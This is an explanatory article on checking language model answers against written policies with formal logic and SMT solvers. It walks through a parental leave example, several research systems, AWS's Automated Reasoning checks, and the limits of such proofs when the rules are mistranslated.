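# Checking language model outputs with formal logic, and making the checks usable by people without training in formal methods

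## What a logic-based check does and what it can prove

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Many companies use language models to answer questions from customers and staff, and some of the answers are fluent and confident but contradict the company's own rules. A guardrail is separate software that checks a language model's input or output and blocks, corrects or flags it. Many guardrails use word lists, statistical classifiers or a second language model that grades the first. A logic-based guardrail stores a written policy as logical formulas, translates the model's answer into the same kind of formulas, and calculates whether the answer follows from the policy.

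The techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to prove things about hardware and software. Specialists can read the formulas, but the person who knows whether the rules of a leave or refund policy are right usually works in human resources or customer service and has never had a reason to learn the notation. This causes much of the practical difficulty in setting up or judging a logic-based check.

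### A leave policy with two rules

Suppose a company's policy on parental leave consists of two sentences: "Employees who work full time and have at least twelve months of service are eligible for parental leave. Eligible employees have 20 days of paid leave." To put this into logic, someone first chooses variables, the things that can differ from one employee to the next. Four are enough here: *full_time* and *eligible*, which are either true or false, and *months* and *leave_days*, which are whole numbers. A formal rule is a formula over such variables, with a fixed meaning that leaves nothing to the reader's judgment:

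- Rule 1: if *full_time* and *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*
- Rule 2: if *eligible*, then *leave_days* = 20

The policy model consists of the variables, a short description of each, and the rules. Translating ordinary language into formulas like these is called formalization, and the result is also called a formalization.

An employee tells the company's chatbot that she works full time and started eighteen months ago, and asks how much paid parental leave she has. The chatbot replies that she has 20 days. The premises are the facts about her that the chatbot takes as given: *full_time* is true and *months* = 18. The claim is the conclusion it draws from them: *leave_days* = 20.

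Formulas are satisfiable when at least one assignment of values to their variables makes them all true. The rules and premises entail the claim when no assignment makes them true and the claim false. The program can't check every assignment one at a time, because *leave_days* could be any whole number. Instead, it adds the negation of the claim, *leave_days* ≠ 20, to the rules and premises and looks for an assignment that satisfies the whole set. The premises meet the condition of Rule 1, so *eligible* must be true. Rule 2 then requires *leave_days* to be 20, which contradicts the negated claim. No assignment satisfies the whole set, which proves that the claim holds in every situation that fits the rules and premises.

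A program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does this work. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes SMT as an extension of the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. An SMT solver also handles whole and real numbers, lists, strings and other kinds of data, so "at least twelve months" can stay a comparison of numbers. Microsoft's Z3 is one such solver.

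A second run, with the claim itself in place of its negation, separates the remaining cases:

| Premises | Claim | Can the claim be false? | Can the claim be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, 18 months | 20 days | No | Yes | Valid |
| Full time, 18 months | 25 days | Yes | No | Invalid |
| Part time, 18 months | 20 days | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

Rule 1 covers people who work full time and does not determine whether a part-time employee is eligible. The solver can therefore produce a counterexample, a situation in which the rules and premises hold and the claim is false: *full_time* false, *months* 18, *eligible* false, *leave_days* 0. It can also produce a situation in which this employee is eligible and has 20 days. A human resources officer might object that part-timers obviously get nothing. The company may have intended that, but the written sentence uses "employees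 who" instead of "only employees who", and the formula has the same gap.

The fourth combination, "no" to both questions, means that the rules and premises contradict each other. Suppose the company adds a rule that employees on probation are not eligible, and a full-time employee with eighteen months of service is on probation. Rule 1 makes him eligible and the new rule makes him ineligible, so no assignment fits the rules and premises, whatever the chatbot claimed. A system that tested only the negated claim would then accept 20 days, 25 days or any other answer as proved. The system therefore has to test first whether the rules and premises can all be true together.

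### Where the guarantee begins and ends

Every system of this kind translates a text into logical formulas, decides a question about them and reports the result in words. Pan and colleagues call these stages problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. Logical soundness means that everything a procedure proves follows from its formulas, so it applies only to the second stage. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

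Suppose the condition fails because the translation of the leave policy drops two words, so that Rule 1 becomes "if *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*". When the chatbot tells the part-time employee that she has 20 days, the solver finds no assignment in which the claim is false and returns "valid". The proof is correct, but it applies to the mistranslated policy, not the one the company wrote.

The chatbot's answer is also translated into logic, and errors can enter there in the same way. If an employee writes that she started "last spring" and the system records *months* = 12 when the true figure is nine, the solver's reasoning will be correct but based on the wrong length of service. The check also takes the premises as given, including the employee's statement that she works full time, so a result of "valid" does not prove that she will get 20 days.

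None of these mistakes produces an error message. Logic-LM includes a repair loop, in which the language model receives the solver's error message about a faulty formula and tries again until the errors stop or it reaches a limit on attempts. The loop helps with formulas that the solver cannot execute, such as one with a variable that the formula never introduces. A version of Rule 1 that omits "full time" would not trigger the loop, because the solver can execute it.

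The software that performs the deciding step can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of proofs written in its own formal language). Two ways of evaluating the same expression in Lean gave different results, an empty piece of text and a non-empty one. The firm used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Dropped conditions in a guardrail's rules are a far more common cause of wrong approvals than such faults.

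### From logic puzzles to a commercial product

Researchers developed the division of labor between language model and solver in several 2023 systems meant to give better answers to reasoning problems. Language models of the time often reached conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning they had written out, but they were good at translating, so the researchers had them translate problems into formal language and left the reasoning to other programs. Logic-LM sent each type of problem to a suitable solver, using Z3 for puzzles from a law-school admission test. Over five datasets, it scored on average 39.2% above the same language models with ordinary prompts and 18.4% above them when they reasoned step by step in prose. SatLM, by Xi Ye and colleagues, also had the model state a problem's constraints and used a satisfiability solver to find the solution. Logic-LM borrowed SatLM's format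 for problems of this kind.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model with a theorem prover for first-order logic, which can express statements about "every" and "some". On ProofWriter, a collection of deduction exercises, a fairly small open model using the prover beat GPT-4 reasoning in prose by 10 percentage points. On FOLIO, whose problems human experts wrote in natural wording, GPT-4 did about equally well with and without the prover, but the two methods failed in different ways. Perhaps the prover's advantage shrinks as the language gets harder to translate into logic. The models compared are now three years old, so the size of the gains is of little use today.

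A guardrail uses the same methods to check thousands of answers written by another program against one policy model. An error in a rule therefore recurs whenever a question involves that rule, whereas a wrong translation in the puzzles affected only one answer because each puzzle had its own facts and rules.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced the first such product from a major cloud provider on December 3, 2024. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), used human resources policies as an example, with constraints on tenure, location and performance, and promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. Customers build the policy model with software that drafts rules from a document they upload. AWS made the product generally available on August 6, 2025. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon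 Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offered "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in the same sentence.

An accuracy figure of 99% can only describe the whole pipeline, including the translation into formulas, and someone has to measure it on examples. A sound solver has no accuracy rate of its own, because a claim either follows from the formulas or does not. The "verifiable proof" in the earlier announcement applies only to the formulas.

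Other companies have since started related work. In November 2026, Luminance, which sells contract-analysis software, announced a test version of a tool that turns contract provisions into formal rules for a theorem prover. In its demonstration, Luminance modeled the rules for board appointments, voting and amendments in Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, which the company says took about ten minutes and cost about $20. It was looking for conflicts and surprises among the provisions themselves rather than checking a chatbot's answer.

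### Proofs have become cheap

Results published by the AI company Anthropic on October 22, 2026 considerably weaken what was until recently the main objection to formal methods, the labor they require. Working with Theorem, a software verification firm, Anthropic had its language model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take "years of expert effort", according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

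The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to find crashes. Claude converted existing crash tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the code meets them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, which cover every input within their stated limits rather than only the sample a crash test tries. The work also exposed defects that testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.

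According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one processor type and of the Linux operating system. Anthropic warns, as relayed in РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into its proof. For example, a decoder proven never to crash may still produce the wrong picture. Rocq can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but it cannot check whether the specification captures what the library's users need.

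Other recent work follows the same pattern. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for under $500, where a comparable job had taken three people five months. In the same article, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, caution that letting AI write the specifications as well can give developers a false sense of security. Microsoft has organized the work on its cryptographic library SymCrypt with this risk in mind. According to its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, AI agents write the proofs, and people concentrate on reviewing the formalized standards and the main properties.

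Mathematicians also separate checking a proof from checking that the theorem states what was intended. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Two organizations from the Lean community ran it through several independent checkers and, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, certified "both the statement and the proof". The checkers can verify that the code proves the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this theorem correctly expresses Riemann's conjecture.

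In a policy guardrail, the policy model serves as the specification. Cryptographers can check a specification against a published standard and consult colleagues who read formal notation. The leave policy's model has to be checked by human resources staff, who may not read that notation. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help them notice that Rule 1 is missing two words.

### Answers, computations and networks

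Claims about AI systems use the word "proof" for several largely unrelated things. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released with academic and industrial partners in November 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. This helps a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. It requires about 72 times as much computation per processor as ordinary operation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). If the model miscounts an employee's leave, FlashProve will still certify that the model produced the wrong answer.

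A logic-based guardrail checks an answer without inspecting the neural network, the very large collection of numbers that determines how a model turns input into output. It works the same way whichever model or person wrote the answer, and its verdict applies only to that answer. A chatbot that has given ten thousand valid answers about leave can still get the next one wrong, so the check has to run every time. Researchers who verify networks themselves try to show that a property holds for every input in a given range, for example that no small change to a photograph alters the label an image classifier assigns to it.

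## Choosing what to check and which method to use

A solver can usually check only some of the sentences in a chatbot's reply. Suppose the employee with eighteen months of service asks about her leave again, and the chatbot replies: "You have 20 days of paid leave. Payroll has you joining in March of last year. Your manager must give you reasonable flexibility over the dates. Congratulations!" A solver can check whether the number of days follows from the policy. No rule implies the joining date, so a program has to compare it with the payroll record. The company has left it to managers to judge what "reasonable flexibility" means, and the congratulations need no check.

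Whoever sets up the guardrail has to sort the expected output this way before anyone writes a formula. A solver can settle a claim only if a written rule covers it, the relevant facts are available as values, and people who know the subject agree on when each term applies. The setup also depends on whether the check covers only the final answer or also the reasoning, figures or official reasons behind it.

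### A final answer against a policy

The simplest check takes the premises and the claim from the finished answer and tests whether the policy model entails the claim, as in the leave example. It requires few translations because it does not cover how the language model reached the answer.

It can also let wrong reasons through. Suppose the chatbot tells the full-time employee that she has 20 days "because everyone gets 20 days after a year". The number is right for her, but the policy doesn't guarantee part-time staff any leave, and she may repeat the reason to a part-time colleague. The system can catch this by treating the reason as a second claim: if *months* ≥ 12, then *leave_days* = 20. It has to test that claim without her facts, because the claim holds whenever *full_time* is true. Without those facts, the solver returns a part-time employee with no leave as a counterexample.

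Omissions are harder to catch than invalid claims. If the company requires employees to apply for leave eight weeks in advance and the chatbot doesn't mention it, every claim in the answer can be valid and the employee can still lose her leave. To catch the omission, the checker needs a separate list of points that any answer on the topic must include.

### The steps of a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a program can check those steps too. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) uses a language model to translate a piece of reasoning into logical expressions, which Z3 then tests. Pei, Du and Jin tried this on ProofWriter and FOLIO and on REVEAL, a set of reasoning texts written by language models, and report higher accuracy than earlier methods. The method also exposed wrong labels in existing datasets.

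*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each step separately using Prolog, a programming language built around logical rules. It runs the entailment test from the leave example, with everything established before the step as the premises and the step as the claim. It also checks whether the step contradicts anything that came before.

A step can also fail because the translation was bad. SymDiag translates each step twice, once directly and once after a language model has restated it in stricter wording that makes hidden assumptions explicit. If the two translations differ in what the step claims, or if the failure disappears after a small change that the text allows, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation rather than the reasoning.

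SymDiag reached an F1 of 70.7 in telling sound chains of reasoning from flawed ones, tested on 240 chains that people had checked by hand. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with false alarms and missed cases. SymDiag beat the other methods in the comparison, but a guardrail that blocked answers on this evidence alone would make many mistakes. Repeated auditing raised the share of items that passed SymDiag's pipeline from 53.4% to 81.4%, largely by removing faulty Prolog code. The higher pass rate is only weak evidence that the translations are correct, because a translation can run and still mean the wrong thing. If both versions of a translation misread a sentence in the same way, they agree and the error goes unnoticed.

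When a system translates a whole problem at once, one bad formula can make the entire translation unusable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) addresses this by checking intermediate conclusions separately. The language model lists these conclusions, names the premises behind each, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. A theorem prover then tests each conclusion. The system keeps those it can prove and drops the rest, but a failed proof doesn't count against the answer. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover then tries to prove the final conclusion, or its negation, from the premises and the proven conclusions.

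Averaged over five language models, the method scored 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on the harder ProverQA, compared with 83.1% and 73.9% for Logic-LM. Across four datasets, it corrected 326 wrong "uncertain" verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong, so it is good at recovering answers that a model nearly reached. However, it returns a verdict of "true" or "false" unchanged, whatever the prover finds, so it doesn't catch mistakes in those verdicts. A guardrail could reuse the step-by-step proofs, but it would have to withhold approval whenever the prover had not proved the final conclusion.

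Checking more steps also requires more translations. If each translation is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the translations in a ten-step chain are right only about 60% of the time. The written steps may also differ from the process that produced the answer, and Canoğlu and Qara do not claim that a proved step reflects the model's internal reasoning. Step-level checks are probably worth the extra work when somebody will rely on the argument itself, as an auditor might, or when the system sends the failed step back to the model for correction. For a leave chatbot, checking the answer and its stated reason is enough.

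### Figures against filed data

Checking numerical claims requires much less free translation if the data are already in a formal structure. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses the financial reports of US companies, which contain XBRL data. These data label each figure with its financial concept, period and unit, and record which items add up to which totals.

For example, to check a chatbot's answer about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, a language model proposes a plan that specifies the quantity, period, unit and formula. Ordinary software then looks up the figures in the filing, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. It also confirms that the filing defines the total as their sum. Z3 compares that sum, $62,151 million, with the chatbot's answer and allows a difference of up to half a million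 dollars, which is half a unit in the last digit the company reports.

VeriFin chooses the formula without using the chatbot's answer. The formula must come from the question, the filing's calculation records, a registry of standard definitions or an explicit definition in the filing's text. If VeriFin can't find a formula in these sources, or can't match a required figure to the right concept and period, it abstains.

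Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six language models' answers to 67 questions from FinanceBench, 403 from TAT-DQA and 600 that the researchers built from company filings (XBRLFiling). VeriFin approved no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. It rejected between 37 and 73 correct answers per model on XBRLFiling. It rejected one correct figure for fiscal 2025 after comparing it with data for 2026.

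The perfect record needs some qualification. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same calculation records that VeriFin uses, and 19 of the 59 formulas in VeriFin's registry are specific to FinanceBench. Some of the samples are also small. VeriFin approved only ten answers from each of the two weakest models on FinanceBench, so the true share of correct approvals could be as low as 69% for each.

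This kind of error is also easier to catch when the answer is a number. If VeriFin reads the wrong year, it will usually calculate a different figure from the chatbot's, whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and so reject the answer. It approves a wrong answer only if both arrive at nearly the same wrong number, which can happen if both misread the question in the same way but rarely happens by chance. Many policy questions have only two possible answers, such as eligible or not eligible, so a mistranslated rule can easily give the same wrong answer as the chatbot. VeriFin's record is therefore weak evidence of how well guardrails for leave policies work.

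### An official explanation against the law it cites

A public agency that stops someone's benefits has to give reasons, and the recipient can challenge them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) checks such reasons against the regulations for CalFresh, California's food assistance program. A language model translates the regulations into rules that carry their legal citations, and the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary. An SMT solver then tests whether the rules, the facts, the stated reason and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, the solver returns a small set of conflicting formulas, called an unsatisfiable core, which points to the regulation involved.

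In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man living alone because his income was too high. His $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and named the income regulation.

The researchers tested 50 appeal cases this way, each in its original and reversed form. The solver's verdict was right every time in four of the five areas of law and 90% of the time in the fifth, student status. The solver was less reliable at identifying the regulation at fault, with F1 scores from 51 for income to 83 for citizenship.

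Reversing the decision creates an unusually obvious contradiction. A defective notice is more likely to involve the wrong income or an overlooked exemption. The San Diego record lists two monthly income limits for a single person, $1,354 and $2,082, which apply to different categories of household. Someone with $1,700 a month would be over one and under the other, and the solver can't determine which limit applies unless the formulas include the conditions for each category.

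More importantly, the framework tests only for consistency. In the leave example's terms, an explanation passes if it is satisfiable, even if it isn't valid. Suppose a notice ended someone's benefits because he owns a bicycle. Unless the rules and facts prove that he is eligible, the solver finds no conflict and the notice passes. To show that the law supports the decision, the system would have to test whether the rules and facts entail it. VeriFin can rely on a consistency test because the filed figures and the formula leave only one possible result.

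### Terms that resist definition

Policies often depend on words such as "reasonable" that nobody can reduce to a threshold. One option is to leave these words out of the formal rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla formalize the parts of the law that agencies routinely cite and acknowledge that their rules can't fully capture discretionary judgments.

Leaving out a single word is dangerous, though. Without "reasonable", the rule "Managers must grant reasonable requests made at least four weeks ahead" would require managers to grant every request made on time. This is the same kind of error as losing "full time" from the leave policy. Dropping the whole rule is safer, because the solver then can't use it to prove that a manager must grant anything.

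A better option is to keep the word as a true-or-false variable, *reasonable_request*, with a description but no definition. The solver can then prove that a manager must grant a request *if* it is reasonable and on time. If the chatbot's answer guarantees approval unconditionally, the solver returns a counterexample in which the request is unreasonable. A person or a language model can supply the missing value.

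*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether a text follows the instructions it was written from. A language model chooses how to check each requirement. The system splits the instructions into separate requirements, writes a short program for each one that code can test, such as the presence of a keyword, and asks a language model to judge the others, such as a positive tone. The Z3 solver combines the results. If a program still fails after several repairs, the language model judges that requirement too. A system of this kind should log how it decided each requirement, because a result of "satisfied" doesn't show whether it came from code or from a language model's judgment.

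Logitext, which Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, describe, brings the language model into the solving itself. One of their examples is a content policy under which a message is disruptive if it addresses a group, the group is defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity or gender, and the message is biased, violent or genocidal. As a formula, this is

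*disruptive* = *C1* ∧ *C2* ∧ (*C3* ∨ *C4* ∨ *C5*),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The language model decides whether each clause applies to a message, and the solver works out the consequences. Logitext can also run in the other direction. Z3 picks a combination of true and false clauses that the policy allows, and the language model writes a message to fit, checks it clause by clause and revises it. This gives a policy team test messages for combinations that nobody had thought of.

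Logitext had mixed results as a classifier. In the larger of two rounds of tests, it did better on seven of ten tasks than a language model that had seen a few worked examples. But on a legal task about companies' disclosures on supplier certification, it scored 33% and the plain model scored 72%. Oh and colleagues trace most failures to wrong judgments about single clauses, including cases where the plain model read the whole text and got it right. Sometimes the annotation caused the error by turning a list of examples into a list of requirements.

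Across 100 runs of the same messages through one policy, the language model usually judged a given clause correctly every time or wrongly every time. Consistent errors are easier to fix because a policy team can find the clause and reword it. A mistaken "yes" to one of several alternatives joined by "or" also does no harm if another alternative is true.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, keep the methods apart. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices. Before the language model writes anything, a logical check makes sure that there is enough information to work from. For a damage narrative, for instance, it requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a damage description and the party involved. Once the text exists, other checks compare it with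 the source material in both directions, looking for invented content and for omissions. Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests of each component:

| What HAIMEDA checks | Method | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logic | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
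| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Dates can be compared exactly, and HAIMEDA accepts 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same day. But the pattern matching missed 17% of invented values, probably because the software has to recognize a value in running text before it can compare it. The similarity scores have a more basic limitation because they measure how closely two statements resemble each other, and an invented statement can closely resemble a true one.

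One expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. With HAIMEDA, his total working time was 30% lower, but his final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are too few to support firm conclusions, though it makes sense to allow for the extra review time when planning a similar system.

### Rules in a prompt

Formal rules can also go into a language model's prompt. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used AWS's software to produce more than 80 formal rules from accounting standards, securities regulation and basic arithmetic. One rule sets return on assets equal to net income divided by average total assets. They put the rules into the prompt of a model that answers financial questions using a calculator, a programming environment and web search.

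No solver compares VERAFI's finished answer with the rules, even though the system's full name includes the word "verified". The published algorithm gives the language model only the English version of each rule, and only as many rules as a preset limit allows. The output looks the same whether the model follows a rule, misapplies it or ignores it, so including rules in the prompt proves nothing about the answer, however precise they are.

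Putting the rules in the prompt may still help. In Akinfaderin and Subramanian's test, the calculator and other tools raised factual correctness, as scored by a language model, from 52.4% to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%. Several of the paper's retrieval scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of perhaps 21 questions, so the gain from the rules would amount to about one answer. A company can put the rules in the prompt and also check the answer afterward, but only the check can justify calling an answer verified.

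### The argument over model judges

A company could skip the formulas and ask a second language model whether an answer agrees with the policy. This model judge doesn't need a formal model of the policy and can read any text.

Supporters of symbolic checks object that nobody can properly inspect a language model judge's decision. Cui and colleagues say that judges' criticisms are subjective and hard to audit, and warn that judges may prefer fluent reasoning to correct reasoning. Sigloch and Benzmüller argue that a language model checking its own output still has the biases that caused the original error. A solver, in contrast, returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same formulas, and can support a rejection with a counterexample.

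Symbolic systems can also share the chatbot's biases, because most of them use a language model for the translation. If that model misreads a rule in the same way as the chatbot, the error will pass the solver's check. The advantage of these systems is that the rules are in a fixed form, so a person can find the misreading and correct it for all later answers, whereas a judge interprets the policy anew each time.

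The strongest reply in favor of judges is that they cover more text and approve more correct answers. Much of what a chatbot writes never becomes a formula, and even where formulas are possible, a symbolic system may reject or abstain on a large share of good answers. Results from Hall and colleagues illustrate both sides. The table compares approvals by a model judge and by VeriFin, with three of the judge's counts of correct answers calculated from its published accuracy and precision (the share of approved answers that are correct):

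| Answers from | Questions | Judge: correct / wrong approved | VeriFin: correct / wrong approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 166 / 87 | 304 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | about 554 / 1 | 560 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | about 57 / 9 | 34 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | about 371 / 31 | 282 / 0 |

On the FinanceBench questions, VeriFin approved 23 fewer correct answers than the judge. That is a serious drawback if staff have to deal with every answer the system doesn't approve.

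But the judge approved about 66 of those 67 answers and caught only one of the ten wrong ones. On TAT-DQA it approved roughly 400 out of 403. A program that approved everything would have done almost as well, so the judge's high count of correct approvals is weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge also had to accept or reject every answer, and one that could abstain might do better.

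As language models improve, accuracy will probably become a weaker reason to use a solver. Oh and colleagues found that a solver helps strong models less than weak ones on questions that require combining several clauses. The case for rules that people can inspect and correct doesn't depend on how good the models are.

When a wrong approval would have serious consequences, the solver should decide the claims it can, and a judge or a person should handle the rest. The two kinds of approval need different labels, because a user who sees the same "verified" mark on both will assume the solver proved both.

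### Matching the rule to a method

| Type of rule or claim | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions with defined terms | Full time with at least twelve months of service | Formulas and a solver that tests entailment |
| A recorded value | The date an employee joined | Direct comparison with the record |
| A calculation from recorded figures | Total operating expenses | Filed figures, a formula chosen without reference to the answer, and abstention when either is missing |
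| An official reason for a decision | Income above the limit | A solver that tests whether the rules and facts entail the decision |
| A multi-step argument that someone will rely on | An auditor's calculation | A separate proof of each step, with unproved steps left open |
| A clear rule with an undefined term | A reasonable request made four weeks ahead | A true-or-false variable that a person or language model fills in, and a solver for the rest |
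| Tone, style or free narrative | A polite reply | A model judge or a person, with the result labeled as a judgment |

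## Turning a written policy into logical rules

Once a company has decided which rules a solver should check, someone has to write them as formulas. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc for short, leave the first draft to a language model. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the component that produces this draft, the Policy Model Creator. Their example is a short admission policy for a park:

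- A ticket costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can cover up to half of their "final admission" with credits. A credit is worth a dollar but costs 60 cents, and the park sells credits in lots of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense.

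The policy is short, but its parts interact. The paragraph on credits changes the discount in the paragraph on seniors, so formalizing either one correctly requires considering both.

### How the Policy Model Creator works

The program first splits the document into passages, which An and colleagues call text spans. Language models reason less reliably over long texts full of distracting material, so the model handles one span at a time. It picks out the statements it can express as formulas and should ignore the rest, such as a sentence welcoming visitors to the park.

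For each statement, the language model writes datatypes, variables and rules. A datatype sets which values a variable can take: true or false, whole numbers, decimal numbers, or one item from a list such as senior, adult and child. A variable can hold only one item from a list at a time, so lists don't suit categories that overlap. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher. Representing this customer takes two true-or-false variables instead of a single *customerType* variable.

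If part of the output is malformed, such as a formula with a missing parenthesis, the program sends it back to the language model with the reason for the failure. As with Logic-LM's repair loop, well-formed but wrong formulas get through. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a stricter loop for Cedar, a language for authorization rules, in which a program also rejects contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model compares the draft with the original instructions.

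At this point every span has its own variables, and two spans may have different names for the same thing, such as *admissionFee* and *entryPrice*. The Policy Model Creator computes an embedding for each variable, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity,

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists, drawn as arrows, point in nearly the same direction. Variables with similar embeddings form a cluster, and the program replaces them with a single variable in every rule. It also renames variables that share a name but belong to different clusters, because *fee* might mean the ticket price in one span and the processing fee in another. Finally, it collects all the rules into one policy model and deletes exact duplicates.

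Descriptions with similar wording don't always mean the same thing. The descriptions of the ticket price before and after the discount look much alike, but merging them would make the park's rules contradict each other.

An and colleagues also ran the program on a 274-page document from a real organization. The program produced 600 datatypes, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and the counts grew steadily with the number of pages. This shows that it can process a long document, but An and colleagues did not measure whether the rules were right.

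### Reading the formulas

ARc writes its rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. SMT-LIB puts the operator before the things it applies to, so "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)` and "x is at least 12" becomes `(>= x 12)`. Two of the park's rules look like this:

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))` | If the visit is in the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. |
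| `(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)` | Twice the number of credits used is no more than the fee after discounts. |

The low-season rule is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost parentheses multiply the base fee by 0.75, the next pair sets the admission fee equal to the result, and the outermost pair makes this depend on the season. In the credit rule, a credit is worth a dollar, so the number of credits can be at most half the fee. Doubling both sides of that inequality gives the formula. The credit rule has no "if" because the limit applies to every visitor.

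The credit rule also resolves an ambiguity in the policy. The park's text limits credits to half of the "final admission", which could mean the price with or without tax. The policy model uses *feeAfterDiscount*, the fee after discounts but before tax. Consider a senior who visits in the low season and uses credits. Her fee is $38.13 before tax and $41.94 after it, so the limit is either $19.06 or $20.97. If she has 20 credits, she can use all of them only if the limit is based on the price with tax. The language model chose one reading, and readers can't tell from the formula that the policy allowed another.

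A wrong symbol can change a rule's meaning as much as a wrong word. One of AWS's sample rules has a comment that full-time employees with "12+ months" get parental leave, but its formula contains `(> tenureMonths 12)`. An employee with exactly twelve months of service qualifies under the comment but not under the formula, which should use `>=`.

ARc uses a subset of SMT-LIB that leaves out statements about "every" or "some" member of a group, because An and colleagues expect that policies written for ordinary readers seldom need complicated statements of this kind. Each rule therefore describes one visitor or one employee. A company that allows only two members of a team to be away at once can still express this limit with a variable for the number of teammates already on leave.

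### Why variables need good descriptions

The language model that translates each question and answer into the policy's variables relies on the variables' descriptions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls them "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". The solver doesn't use the descriptions, and would reach the same verdicts if *tenureMonths* were called *x7* and had no description.

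Suppose an employee writes that she has worked at the company for two years. If the variable *tenureMonths* is described as "How long the employee has worked", the language model may record 2 instead of 24. AWS recommends something closer to "The number of complete months the employee has been continuously employed", followed by an instruction to convert years to months and to use 0 for new hires. A good description explains what the variable represents, its unit, how people refer to it, and how to handle values at the limits of its range.

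Overlapping variables cause trouble for the same reason. If a policy model contains both *tenureMonths* and *monthsOfService*, the language model has no way to determine which one to use. It may put an employee's length of service in a variable that the eligibility rule doesn't use, and the solver will then treat the length of service as unknown.

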